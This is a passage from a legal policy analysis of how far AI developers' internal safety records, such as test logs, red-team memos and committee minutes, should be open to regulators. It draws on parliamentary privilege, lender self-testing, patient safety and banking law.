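The same court made the test stricter in *Chagnon v. Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec* (2018). Three security guards at Quebec's legislature had used its surveillance cameras to look into rooms at a nearby hotel. The legislature's president dismissed them and claimed that no labour arbitrator could review the decision. The majority held that the legislature had to need the immunity itself, and that a connection between guarding the building and the legislature's work was not enough. It found that the legislature could function well even if an arbitrator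 reviewed the dismissals.

A developer would probably meet the first part of the test, because a safety committee's discussion is closely connected with making models safe. It would also have to show that the committee could not work properly if a regulator read the minutes, and there is little evidence of that.

The majority in *Chagnon* also noted that the legislature had passed a law putting its staff under ordinary labour rules and had never exempted the guards. It took this as a sign that the legislature did not consider exclusive control necessary. By the same reasoning, a developer weakens its claim to protection when it opens its records to outsiders. OpenAI showed its transcripts to METR and Redwood, for instance, and developers that sign the EU Code agree to explain their release decisions to the AI Office. A developer could answer that evaluators cannot fine it, but that answer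 does not cover the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and so belongs to a body that can.

Canadian courts decide whether a legislature's privilege exists and how far it extends, but they do not review how the legislature uses it. A developer's privilege on this model might be narrow, but a judge could not set it aside for any record it covered, even one showing that the company had concealed a serious danger.

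Some critics think the necessity test gives judges too much power. *The Judicialisation of Parliamentary Privilege in Canada* calls the Canadian experience a "cautionary tale" and argues that courts are hollowing out privilege by narrowing its scope. Two dissenting judges in *Chagnon* also wanted more deference to legislatures. The concern is reasonable when one branch of government decides what another needs, but a private company has no constitutional role for judges to intrude on.

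### False expense claims in the UK Parliament

In *R v Chaytor and others* (2010), three former members of Parliament argued before the UK Supreme Court that the criminal courts could not try them for false accounting over expenses such as mortgage payments, rent and IT services. The Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts from questioning "proceedings in Parliament", and each House also claims a broader right to manage its own affairs.

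The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. For actions outside debates and committees, it asked how closely the action was connected with that core work, and whether the work would suffer if courts could examine the action. It concluded that scrutiny of expense claims would inhibit only "the making of dishonest claims".

The court usefully refined the candour argument by considering what scrutiny would discourage and whether that would be a loss. An executive who expects a regulator to read the decision note may hesitate to overrule a well-founded warning, and the law has little reason to prevent that hesitation.

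The court also distinguished between carrying out the expenses scheme and the parliamentary committees' decisions about the scheme, and the prosecution concerned only the former. A regulator could often make the same distinction by checking whether a developer followed its safety framework, without reading what its staff argued while drafting it.

The judges gave policy reasons for keeping the privilege narrow. Its protection is absolute, it can deny a remedy to people who have been harmed, and it can prevent prosecution even though Parliament has only limited powers to punish its members. Most of these reasons apply at least as strongly to AI developers, whose only power to punish is to discipline or dismiss staff.

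The judgment also discusses a member who makes a statement in Parliament and repeats it outside. Someone can sue over the repetition, even though the trial will inevitably test whether the original statement was honest. Similarly, if a developer tells customers that its safety committee approved a model, a regulator should be able to check the claim against the committee's minutes.

India's Supreme Court has narrowed the protection in the same way. In 1998 it held that privilege could protect legislators from prosecution for taking bribes in connection with their votes. It later applied a functional analysis and a necessity test, and concluded that privilege does not cover bribery (Supreme Court of India, 2024).

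### Opinions before a government decision

The deliberative process privilege is the legal rule that comes closest to protecting the fifth committee member's argument. It lets a US federal agency withhold a record that is both deliberative and predecisional, meaning written before the agency decided. Its purpose is to let officials advise frankly and to prevent the public from mistaking a rejected proposal for official policy. Private developers cannot claim this privilege, but a legislature could create a similar one for them.

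The Supreme Court has set two limits on the privilege. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), it indicated that agencies generally have to release purely factual material if they can separate it from the advice. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), it held that the privilege does not cover documents explaining a decision the agency has already made. An agency that expressly adopts an earlier memo as its reasoning also loses the protection for that memo. So if the chief executive in the invented example wrote in the note "I approve for the reasons the majority gave", the majority's reasons would lose their protection, but the fifth member's would keep it.

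Facts and opinions are sometimes hard to separate. In *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974), a federal appeals court let an agency withhold its staff's summaries of evidence from a long hearing on the pesticide DDT, because the choice of facts revealed what the staff considered important. But the full evidence was already public, so a developer could fairly use this case to withhold a committee member's selection of test results only if the regulator already had all the logs.

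The privilege is also qualified, so a judge can order disclosure if the need for the record outweighs the harm of disclosing it. Many courts refuse to apply the privilege when they have good reason to suspect government misconduct.

Agencies usually invoke the government's privilege against the public or an opponent in a lawsuit. It protects records much less from an agency's own inspector general, because a 2016 federal statute gives inspectors general access to all of their agencies' records unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. A developer that cites the privilege as a model for withholding records from its regulator is therefore asking for more protection than the government usually gets.

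### A privilege for lenders that test themselves

In 1996 Congress created a privilege that binds regulators, for lenders that test whether they discriminate against credit applicants. Under the U.S. Code, neither an applicant nor a government agency may obtain or use the results of a qualifying test in a case or investigation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The D.C. Circuit, which had earlier refused TRW a privilege against the FTC, regarded such exceptions as a matter for Congress.

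Suppose a bank sends pairs of actors to 40 branches to ask about a mortgage. The actors in each pair describe identical finances but differ in race. At nine branches, the Black actor receives worse treatment. The CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a regulation and commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets four main conditions for keeping the results private:

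- The bank ran the test voluntarily. Data that a law or government authority requires does not count.
- It designed the test specifically to check whether it was complying with the Act.
- The test produced new facts that the bank could not have found in its loan files or similar records.
- If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the bank takes action that is reasonably likely to remedy the cause and the effects.

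The bank's own claim that it has fixed the problem does not settle the last point. If an agency challenges the privilege, a judge may have to read the results in private to decide whether the correction is adequate. If the correction is still under way, the bank needs at least a plan and a way to show progress.

A bank that meets the conditions can withhold a test's data, drafts and final report, along with its staff's opinions about the results. But the regulator can still learn whether the bank ran a test, when and how it did so, and which parts of its business the test covered. The regulator can also get real customers' loan files, the bank's lending standards and the minutes of its loan committee. Those minutes are the closest equivalent to the minutes of an AI developer's safety committee, and the CFPB expressly excludes them from the privilege.

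The bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives any of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or uses them to defend itself. It can share them without losing it if the recipient is an outside auditor or consultant who works for the bank on compliance. Once a court has found a violation or the bank has admitted one, an agency can obtain the results, but only to decide the penalty or remedy. The privilege also does not apply in some other lawsuits, such as one brought only under a state's fair lending law.

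Unlike the deliberative process privilege, which encourages officials to give frank advice, this one protects facts, because its purpose is to encourage lenders to produce information that would not otherwise exist. The regulator also loses fairly little by not seeing the bank's test data, because it can still learn from the loan files how the bank treated real customers.

Before release, a frontier model has no customers whose experience a regulator could examine, so the developer's test logs may be the best evidence of what it can do. A regulator could run its own tests, but they might miss a problem that the developer found only after thousands of trials. State laws and developers' own frameworks also require much of the developer's testing, so that testing would not count as voluntary.

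A legislature that copied the lenders' rule exactly would therefore protect only voluntary tests. Dropping the condition that tests be voluntary could hide most of the evidence about a dangerous model. Congress offered lenders this incentive, but that does not prove that they test more because of it.

### Five questions for a disputed record

The following test is a synthesis of these rules. No court or legislature has adopted it. A judge or another independent reviewer would apply the questions in order to each passage that a developer wanted to withhold:

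1. Would the record exist anyway? If a law, the developer's published framework or ordinary engineering requires it, the regulator gets it.
2. Is the passage fact or opinion? The regulator gets the facts.
3. Did the opinion precede the decision? The regulator gets the decision, the reasons for it and any later justification.
4. Has the developer corrected the hazard? If not, the regulator gets the opinion as well.
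5. Does the regulator need the opinion for a safety task? If so, it gets the opinion even though the developer has corrected the hazard.

A passage stays private only if none of the five answers requires disclosure. The developer would have to prove its case on the first four questions, as the House of Commons had to prove necessity in *Vaid*, and on the fifth the regulator would have to explain why it needs the passage.

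#### Would the record exist anyway?

A privilege meant to encourage people to create records achieves nothing for records they have to create anyway. A reviewer can often tell from the developer's published framework whether a record was required, without opening the disputed document.

The main objection is that a developer could relabel its records, for example by calling an ordinary evaluation a "voluntary self-assessment" or marking a finished report as a draft. The reviewer therefore has to consider how staff used a record and ignore its title. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court protected drafts that an agency had not adopted, but warned that an agency could not hide a final decision by leaving it in draft form. The lenders' rule has a similar safeguard. If a test has several purposes, only the part that checks compliance with the Act is privileged.

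Lenders must also disclose that a test took place, and its method, scope and dates. If developers had to do the same, a regulator could notice that a company had started calling all its tests voluntary. These safeguards do not help if managers move the frank discussion into a document whose existence they hide, though hiding it from a valid subpoena would put them at serious legal risk.

#### Is the passage fact or opinion?

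Choosing and applying a risk threshold involves both fact and judgement. In the invented case, the model broke into a practice server in 31 of 4,000 trials, or about 0.78 per cent. Suppose the developer's danger threshold is 1 per cent. The measured rate is below it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 per cent, so the true rate could be above it. Someone had to choose the threshold, and staff have to decide whether to compare it with the measured rate or the top of the interval, and how much to allow for the two tests that ended early.

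The threshold, the method of comparison and the assumptions are not pure facts, but a regulator cannot interpret "the model falls short of the threshold" without knowing them. The test should therefore treat them as part of the developer's decision and require their disclosure. The lenders' rule similarly leaves a bank's lending standards open to regulators. An earlier email in which an engineer argued for a threshold of 0.5 per cent would still count as opinion, and the test's next question would apply to it.

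#### Did the opinion precede the decision?

The case for privacy is strongest for advice given before a decision, because advisers might otherwise hesitate to give it. It is weaker for a justification written afterwards, because the company is then explaining a decision it has already made.

Applied strictly, this rule would leave post-incident reviews unprotected because they always come after the release. That would be odd, since the candour argument is unusually strong for them, as even the Ninth Circuit seemed to accept in *Dowling*. The reviewer should therefore ask which decision the opinion was meant to inform. Engineers who criticise the original testing so that managers can improve it are giving advice before the decision about what to change, so that advice should be protected. If they are only defending the original release, the regulator should see what they wrote.

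#### Has the developer corrected the hazard?

This condition comes from the lenders' privilege. It would reward a developer for acting on what its staff found, and prevent the developer from keeping a warning secret while still exposing people to the danger.

In the invented case, the chief executive ordered extra monitoring but did not fix the flaw. The developer could argue that monitoring was a reasonable correction and that only hindsight makes it look inadequate. A fair reviewer would ask whether monitoring was likely to stop someone who had the dangerous prompt, given what the developer knew at the time. If the developer had never tested that, it could not prove its case. A patch would raise the same issue. Attackers might get around it by rewording the prompt, so the developer would need to retest the model after patching it.

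The regulator could help check the correction because it would already have the facts from the second question, including the prompt. It could try that prompt on the current model without reading anybody's opinion.

#### Does the regulator need the opinion for a safety task?

Regulators often need a developer's reasoning more than anything else, because test logs cannot show whether managers understood a danger and went ahead anyway. An attorney general who must prove what managers believed is in much the same position as the plaintiff in *Herbert v. Lando*.

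The fifth question deals with this by allowing the regulator to override the protection. The regulator would have to name a safety task, such as finding out whether the company ignores warnings, and explain why the facts and the decision note were not enough. Wanting to embarrass the company or find out its political opinions would not qualify.

Under this answer, the protection gives way in the most serious investigations, the ones employees are most likely to fear, so it may do little to encourage candour. The answer also resembles the test of particular need that the Supreme Court rejected in the University of Pennsylvania's case, so in the United States a legislature would almost certainly have to enact it. However, it would apply only to the few passages that got past the first four questions.

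### The result for the launch file

Assume that the developer fixed the flaw only after the break-in, and that no law or framework required it to write a post-incident review.

| Record | How the questions apply | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | They would exist anyway | Everything |
| Evaluation report | It would exist anyway | Everything, including the staff's judgement that the model probably falls short of the threshold |
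| Red-team memo | The prompt is a fact, and the developer released the model without correcting the flaw | Everything that attorney-client privilege does not cover |
| Safety committee minutes | The framework requires a record of the outcome, and the arguments concern a hazard that the developer had not corrected before release | Everything except any legal advice, including the fifth member's case for delay |
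| Executive's decision note | It would exist anyway, and it records the decision and the reasons | Everything except any legal advice |
| Post-incident review | The reconstruction is fact, while the criticism is opinion about a hazard the developer has now corrected | The reconstruction, and the criticism only if the regulator needs it |

The reviewer reaches different results for the minutes and the review partly because the deadline for correcting the flaw differs. The minutes informed the release decision, so the developer should have fixed the flaw before release. The review informed the repairs, so a later fix is enough. If a later fix were enough for the minutes too, a developer could ignore a warning, wait for an accident, fix the flaw and then claim that the original warning was private.

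If the committee had instead agreed to the three-week delay and the engineers had fixed the flaw, the fifth member's argument would have reached the final question. A regulator would have had little reason to read it, and it would probably have stayed private.

The five questions leave the red-team memo's existing legal privilege alone, just as the lenders' rule lets a bank rely on other privileges.

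### The case for no immunity from regulators

The results in the table also support the view that regulators should see everything except legal advice. After five questions and possibly a private inspection by a judge, the only other material the developer can withhold is some engineers' criticism of their own work, and the regulator may get that too. A developer with many lawyers could dispute thousands of passages this way, and might release another model before the judge had finished reviewing them.

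A simple rule of access would avoid these disputes and match how US courts have treated most such claims against federal agencies since *TRW*. A legislature that wanted to protect candour could still bar private litigants from using the records.

The best argument for keeping a small immunity is that it would reward developers for fixing flaws. A developer that knew a fix would keep its engineers' criticism private might fix flaws sooner and let the engineers write more freely. But this incentive matters only if fear of the regulator currently makes engineers write less, and nobody has measured that at an AI developer. Until someone does, the case for a simple rule of access seems stronger.

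### The case for a broader rule

Others might object that the test protects too little and is too hard to predict. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court warned that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". The fifth committee member must decide what to say before she knows whether managers will fix the flaw. Under the test, the privacy of her argument depends on what they do later, which she can't control. A rule that protected everything said in a safety committee would let her speak with confidence.

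This is a serious weakness in the fourth question, though perhaps more for her managers than for her. If they ignore her warning and a regulator reads the minutes, the regulator will see that she was right and they were wrong to ignore her. They have more to fear from an accurate record, and they may also control who writes the minutes. The test could therefore make managers less willing to record dissent even if it didn't make her less willing to speak. A developer's framework could reduce this problem by giving every committee member the right to put an objection on the record.

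A broad rule would have much greater downsides. The regulator could not read the fifth member's argument even after the break-in, when it would be strong evidence that the company had ignored a warning. Managers would also have a reason to bring ordinary business decisions to the safety committee to keep the discussion private. Broad protections can grow in other ways over time, too.

A protection also does not need to be broad to be predictable. A rule that lets regulators see everything except legal advice is as predictable as one that hides every committee discussion. Even a narrow privilege can be fairly predictable if its drafters list the main types of record in advance, as the CFPB did by naming loan committee minutes as open to regulators. A law for AI developers could specify that test results, risk thresholds, committee votes and decision notes are always open, and that engineers'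 criticism in a voluntary review is private once the company has fixed the flaw. Engineers would then mostly know before writing whether regulators could see what they wrote, and the main uncertainty would be whether the fix was good enough.

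## How protections from disclosure widen or shrink over time

If a legislature protected a small part of a developer's safety file from disclosure, the protection might not stay small. Developers would arrange their records to fit the rule, and judges would have to apply it to cases its drafters never considered. In American law, protections have widened in at least five ways, often without any change to a statute, though a few have shrunk or disappeared.

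### Moving records into a protected channel

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, and blamed most errors on faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Hospitals had little reason to share what they learned from mistakes, because an injured patient's lawyer might obtain it. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

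Under the Act, a hospital or pharmacy can collect information about errors in an internal "patient safety evaluation system" and send it to a patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that looks for patterns across many providers. With a few exceptions, nobody can subpoena what the provider prepares and reports for this purpose. Congress did not extend this protection to medical records or to anything the provider collects or keeps separately from the system.

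The weakness of this design is that a hospital can put a record it needed anyway into the protected system. Justice Scott's lead opinion in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) dealt with such a record. Luvetta Goff died in 2011 after complications in elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and a surgical nurse filed an incident report the same day. State rules required hospitals to keep these reports, but by then the hospital wrote all of them in its patient safety system, which forwarded them to the outside organisation every 45 days. When Goff's family asked for the report, her surgeons claimed it was privileged.

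The Kentucky Supreme Court rejected the claim. Scott reasoned that Congress had not meant to let a hospital gain a federal privilege by storing state-mandated information only in a protected database. He told the trial judge to inspect the report privately and separate the required information from the rest. The main dissenter, Justice Abramson, agreed that the family was entitled to the information but objected to letting judges search the protected system for it. She would have made the hospital supply it from the ordinary records that state law required.

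In *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described two ways some providers seemed to be misusing the Act. According to HHS, some kept legally required records only in the protected system, then claimed both that they had met the record-keeping rule and that the records were secret. Others created the required record elsewhere, copied it into the system, destroyed the original and refused to hand over the copy.

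HHS answered that an original record required by health regulators is never protected, wherever the provider keeps it. It also dropped its earlier view that a copy in the system stayed protected after the original was no longer available. It told providers to run two separate systems, one for required records and one for voluntary analysis.

Kentucky's courts later settled on a similar division. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the Supreme Court of Kentucky noted that *Tibbs* had no force as precedent because no majority had agreed on its reasoning. The court held that if a hospital meets its state duties with separate documents, a judge has no reason to review documents in the protected system. The law firm HortySpringer, in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), described the decision as rolling back the narrow reading in *Tibbs*.

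A more recent Kentucky case shows how much information a privilege can shield. Marietta Jones broke her hip in a hospital fall in 2022 and could not remember it. Her medical record did not explain where or how she fell. The hospital withheld an eight-page incident report from that day and a 40-page root cause analysis. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, Justice Bisig (2025) ordered the hospital to produce the incident report because state rules required hospitals to track incidents. But she held that the privilege covered the whole analysis, including its facts, so Jones would have to get any further facts from witnesses or other documents.

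A similar law for AI developers could therefore hide the engineers' reconstruction of the break-in as well as their criticism in the invented post-incident review, unless another law required the developer to write a reconstruction.

### From patients' lawyers to state regulators

When Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, it was mainly worried that fear of lawsuits discouraged hospitals from sharing mistakes. But the Act's wording also blocks administrative subpoenas, the kind regulators use. In *Department of Financial & Professional Regulation v. Walgreen Co.*, Justice McLaren (2012) applied the Act to block a subpoena from the Illinois agency that licenses pharmacists.

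In July 2010 the agency subpoenaed Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, for "all incident reports of medication error" involving three named pharmacists. Walgreens required staff to enter each dispensing error into an electronic system and sent the reports to a patient safety organisation. According to Katten's *Illinois Appellate Court Upholds Application of Patient Safety Act to Deny Access*, Walgreens had created that organisation, and the federal government had certified it in January 2009.

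A Walgreens vice president swore that the company had no other incident reports about medication errors. The agency replied with documents from an earlier lawsuit, including a manager's performance review that mentioned "a high number of incidents". The court found that these documents concerned breaches of company policy and were not incident reports. It upheld the dismissal of the agency's case, so the agency could not use the subpoenas to read Walgreens' reports about the three pharmacists' errors.

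The agency was partly responsible for its own defeat. It had asked only for incident reports, when a broader subpoena might have reached personnel files, and it had not properly requested time to gather more evidence. Scott later pointed out that the Illinois opinion identified no state rule requiring Walgreens to create or file the reports. Such a rule would probably have put the reports outside the privilege.

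Still, the decision is a warning for legislatures that want to protect AI developers' candour from private litigants without limiting regulators' access. If they copied the Act's list of blocked subpoenas, they would block regulators too.

### A looser test of purpose

Attorney-client privilege can widen when courts change how they treat documents written partly for legal advice and partly for other reasons. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a former employee of a military contractor claimed that the company had tolerated kickbacks and inflated costs in Iraq, and he sought the records of its internal investigations. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them because defence contracting rules and the company's own policy required the investigations even if nobody wanted legal advice.

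A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the order. It held that the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even one required by regulation. The judges feared that the trial judge's test would strip the privilege from most internal investigations, since many industries must now run compliance programmes. That concern was reasonable, but the decision also lets a company keep a legally required investigation confidential by having lawyers lead it for a genuine legal purpose.

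Not all courts have followed. In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, looked to the primary purpose of a communication. It left open whether, in a very close case, it would be enough for legal advice to be one of several primary purposes. The US Supreme Court agreed to resolve the disagreement and heard arguments in January 2023, but dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it.

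The patient safety privilege has widened in much the same way. A Florida hospital group dismissed Tara Loux, a doctor, after surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and asked for the group's files on colleagues who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered the group to produce the files because it also used them for purposes such as internal peer review. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit held that the Act does not require files to serve a single purpose to be privileged. The court rejected a chart in the 2016 guidance that suggested otherwise, saying that the guidance was not law and contradicted HHS's own regulation.

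The trial judge read the files in private and ruled that they were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024). HortySpringer's *Patient Safety Organizations*, a podcast for the health industry, advertised the appeal decision as a source of "new opportunities". But the appeal court did not allow hospitals to hide records that the state required, and it relied on the fact that BayCare had created separate documents for Florida's regulators.

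### A broader meaning of "confidential"

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records, but it exempts "confidential" commercial information that an agency obtains from a company. Congress did not define the word. From 1974, courts generally treated information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future or cause the company substantial competitive harm.

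*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) concerned safety reports about nuclear power plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry had set up an institute to study safety problems, partly from candid accounts by plant workers. The institute voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them. A campaign group asked for copies.

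The D.C. Circuit kept the old test for information that companies had to submit. It created a much easier test for information submitted voluntarily, which is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Four of the 11 judges dissented, including future Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement of competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held, by six votes to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

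Under the old test, an outsider could argue that release would do little harm. Now the outcome depends mostly on whether the company usually keeps such information private. Frontier developers already treat nearly all their test results as private, so journalists would have difficulty using this law to get results that a developer gave to a federal agency.

But neither decision limits what regulators can read. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the institute's reports throughout, and the D.C. Circuit wanted to make sure it kept receiving them. Protection from public disclosure can grow without harming oversight, provided the regulator can compel companies to submit what they do not volunteer.

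### A function that courts described more broadly

A limit based on function can also widen, as the ministerial exception to employment discrimination law has. The exception gives immunity from liability rather than from disclosure, but it is a useful test of whether a functional limit holds.

*Hosanna-Tabor v. EEOC* (2012) concerned a Lutheran school that dismissed Cheryl Perich, a teacher who had been ill with narcolepsy, after she threatened to take legal action. The Supreme Court unanimously held that she was a minister, but refused to set a rigid formula for deciding who is one. It considered her formal title, the religious training behind it, her own use of it and her religious duties, such as leading prayers.

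Eight years later, *Our Lady of Guadalupe School v. Morrissey-Berru* involved two teachers at Catholic primary schools who lacked the title of minister and had much less religious training. The Court ruled against both, seven to two. It based its decision on what an employee does, and held that teaching the faith was enough. It also gave weight to the schools' explanation of the teachers' role.

Focusing on the work made sense, because many religions do not use the title "minister". It also removed conditions that had kept the exception small. Later courts had to decide how much religious work an employee must do:

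- In 2024 the Fourth Circuit applied the exception to a Catholic school's drama and English teacher, although the school had agreed not to rely on it.
- In 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied it to a customer service job at World Vision, a Christian charity, where staff speak and pray with donors.
- In 2021 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to apply it to a professor of social work at a Christian college, who had to integrate faith into her teaching but did not teach religion.

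The Massachusetts decision shows the limit still has some effect. An AI law that protected people who "perform safety functions" would face the same pressure to cover more people. A developer could say that its product managers help keep models safe, and a judge who deferred to the developer's description of their jobs might agree.

### Device makers lose an exemption for their audits

For nearly 30 years, makers of medical devices had something close to what AI developers might want. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires these companies to audit their own quality controls. Under a rule with the reference 21 CFR 820.180(c), FDA inspectors did not have access to three kinds of report:

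- internal quality audits;
- senior managers' reviews of the quality system;
- audits of suppliers.

The justification was that protection would encourage candour. Inspectors could still see the company's audit procedures, customer complaints and records of how it had corrected defects. If inspectors asked, a senior manager had to certify in writing that the company had carried out the audits, and when, and that it had taken any necessary corrective action.

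The FDA removed the exemption in February 2026, when it replaced its own quality rules with ones based on ISO 13485, an international standard without this exemption. Many manufacturers were already showing these reports to auditors working for other countries' regulators, which made it harder to argue that audits would fail if officials could read the reports. Companies had asked the FDA to keep the exemption, and some warned that auditors would become less candid.

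Researchers could now test that warning by comparing audits from before and after the change, if the companies allow it, though it is too early for much evidence. This comparison would be a better guide for AI developers than studies of central bankers, because the new reader is a safety regulator that can punish the company.

### Florida opens its hospital records

In 2004 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records about "any adverse medical incident", including incidents that could have caused an injury but didn't. Trial lawyers led the campaign during a political fight over malpractice, as the public broadcaster WGCU (2015) recounts. The amendment overrode laws that had kept hospitals' peer reviews out of lawsuits, according to Foley & Lardner's *Peer Review Protections After Amendment 7* (2008). State health inspectors could already read hospitals'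 incident reports, so the amendment mainly changed what patients and their lawyers could see.

Congress passed the Patient Safety Act a year later, and hospitals argued that its federal privilege overrode the amendment. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017), in an opinion by Justice Pariente. The hospital had withheld reports stored in its patient safety system but never sent to a patient safety organisation. The court held that the reports were not privileged because state law required the hospital to create and keep them. WUSF's *Justices Rule Medical Documents Must Be Disclosed* reports a vote of five to two.

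Hospitals have since recovered some protection. Judge Nordby (2022), in *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles*, ruled that the federal privilege covered a report about a newborn who was later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. State law did not require the report, and the hospital had sent it to its patient safety organisation. The court asked Florida's Supreme Court to review the question. According to the law firm Post & Schell, a concurring judge thought trial courts had vastly expanded the amendment, so people on both sides of this dispute complain of expansion.

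In 2023 the same appeals court applied the privilege to a report about a hospital visitor who slipped and fell. The court did not consider it important that she was not a patient (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery*, 2023). Congress had wanted hospitals to learn from medical errors, and a visitor's fall is not closely related to that purpose.

### Why some protections grew and others shrank

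Many of these protections grew when the organisation holding the records could influence whether the records qualified. Walgreens chose where to file its error reports, and the military contractor put its investigations under its legal department. A company can now help make information confidential by consistently keeping it private, and a religious employer describes its own staff's duties. An organisation can do these things without bad faith, since a sensible one will use whatever protection the law offers.

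The limits held better when someone else had specified which records the protection could not cover. Kentucky and Florida required hospitals to create incident reports, and courts in both states refused to let hospitals withhold those reports by placing them in a protected system. The FDA's exemption named three kinds of report, and that list did not change between 1997 and when the exemption was repealed.

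Opponents also need the power to change the rule. The FDA had written its exemption and could repeal it through its normal procedure. HHS was interpreting a statute, so the Eleventh Circuit could disregard part of its guidance. Florida's trial lawyers could go directly to voters, but a federal statute then overrode part of what they won.

Court procedure may also help privileges widen. Courts often hear an immediate appeal against an order to disclose privileged records, because nobody can undo the disclosure. The military contractor, the Florida hospitals and the Kentucky hospital all obtained early review on that ground. People who are refused records usually have to wait until their case ends to appeal, and many settle or give up first. Higher courts may therefore hear more complaints that a privilege is too narrow than that it is too broad, although they do not always accept the complaints.

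These cases cannot establish how often protections widen, because they were chosen for having changed, and a privilege that stays the same for decades produces few notable rulings. Even under a single statute, the Patient Safety Act, protection has both widened and narrowed. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to follow every disclosure privilege that legislatures created in a given period, including those that nobody disputed. The rapid spread of environmental audit laws in the 1990s was a different kind of growth, because more states adopted a privilege without any one privilege necessarily becoming broader.

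The cases show that each route exists, which is enough reason for legislators to consider all of them when drafting a new protection.

### Which routes are open to AI developers

Two of the five routes are open to frontier developers under existing law. The others would need a new statute.

| Route | What a developer would need | Is it open now? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving records into a protected channel | A law that privileges records sent to a safety organisation or auditor | No |
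| Extending protection from litigants to regulators | A privilege against litigants, worded broadly enough to cover regulators' subpoenas | No |
| Loosening the purpose test | Lawyers who direct an investigation or test partly to give legal advice | Yes, but it depends on the court |
| Redefining "confidential" | Information that the developer keeps private and gives to a federal agency | Yes, but only against the public |
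| Describing a function more broadly | A law that protects a task, such as safety deliberation | No |

The purpose test is the most immediate concern for regulators. Developers can already arrange red-teaming through lawyers, and the *Kellogg Brown & Root* test would help them answer the objection that state law required the work anyway. But OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, where a federal court would apply the Ninth Circuit's stricter test. California state courts consider the dominant purpose of the lawyer-client relationship, so the result could also depend on whether the investigator was federal or state.

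A protected channel would be more powerful, and one could plausibly develop from the Illinois audits. Suppose the state later made audit records privileged to encourage developers to be frank with their auditors. The invented developer could then put its safety committee's minutes in the audit file and refuse to give them to the attorney general. To prevent this, the legislature could require developers to keep minutes, test results and decision notes outside the audit file, and specify that sending a copy to an auditor does not protect the original.

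Existing AI laws would help less than Kentucky's hospital rules did, because they mostly require developers to publish or file summaries. A developer could produce the summary and keep the fuller analysis in the protected channel. That would be much harder if the law also required the underlying records.

Legislators could also follow the FDA's example and let a regulator create a narrow exemption by rule. If the exemption began to hide important evidence, the regulator could withdraw it without waiting for a new statute. Employees might not trust an exemption that the regulator could revoke, but legislators could reduce that problem by applying any withdrawal only to records that employees write afterwards.

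## Letting regulators see the records while limiting how they use them

A legislature that wants candid safety reviews can let a regulator read them but limit whom the regulator may tell and what penalties it may base on them. US banking, US aviation and British finance have combined these limits in different ways, and each has had failures that an AI law could try to avoid.

### Bank examiners and legal privilege

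Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They usually start by requesting loan files, internal audit reports, and the minutes of the board and its risk committee. They read these records, interview staff, and discuss problems with managers. Their confidential report rates the bank and lists what it must fix, and they later check whether it has done so.

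Examiners may read legal advice too. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* says that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's own lawyers, whereas privilege usually constrains investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* presents the case of lawyers who dispute that examiners can insist on this access.

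The law firm K&L Gates notes that most courts outside banking reject selective waiver. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), for example, the Ninth Circuit held that giving privileged documents to the government waives the privilege "as to the world at large". The prosecutors' promise to keep the documents confidential did not preserve the privilege.

A contractual duty to share records may not preserve privilege either. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave privileged records to Defense Department auditors, and the tax authorities later asked for them. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* explains that a federal appeals court considered the disclosure voluntary because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor. A company has a better chance of keeping its privilege if it discloses only after objecting and losing in court, which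 gives it a reason to resist requests for its records.

Congress removed this problem for banks in 2006 with 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). Under its original wording, reproduced in vLex's *Dodd Frank Update*, any person who submits information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority during supervision keeps any privilege over it against everyone except the recipient. If the hypothetical developer had been a bank, it could have shown its examiner the red-team memo without giving the injured company's lawyers a new argument for demanding it.

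When Congress created the CFPB in 2010, it left the bureau off the list of agencies, and banks worried about giving it privileged records until Congress added it in 2012. An AI law would need to name every regulator it was meant to cover, including state attorneys general.

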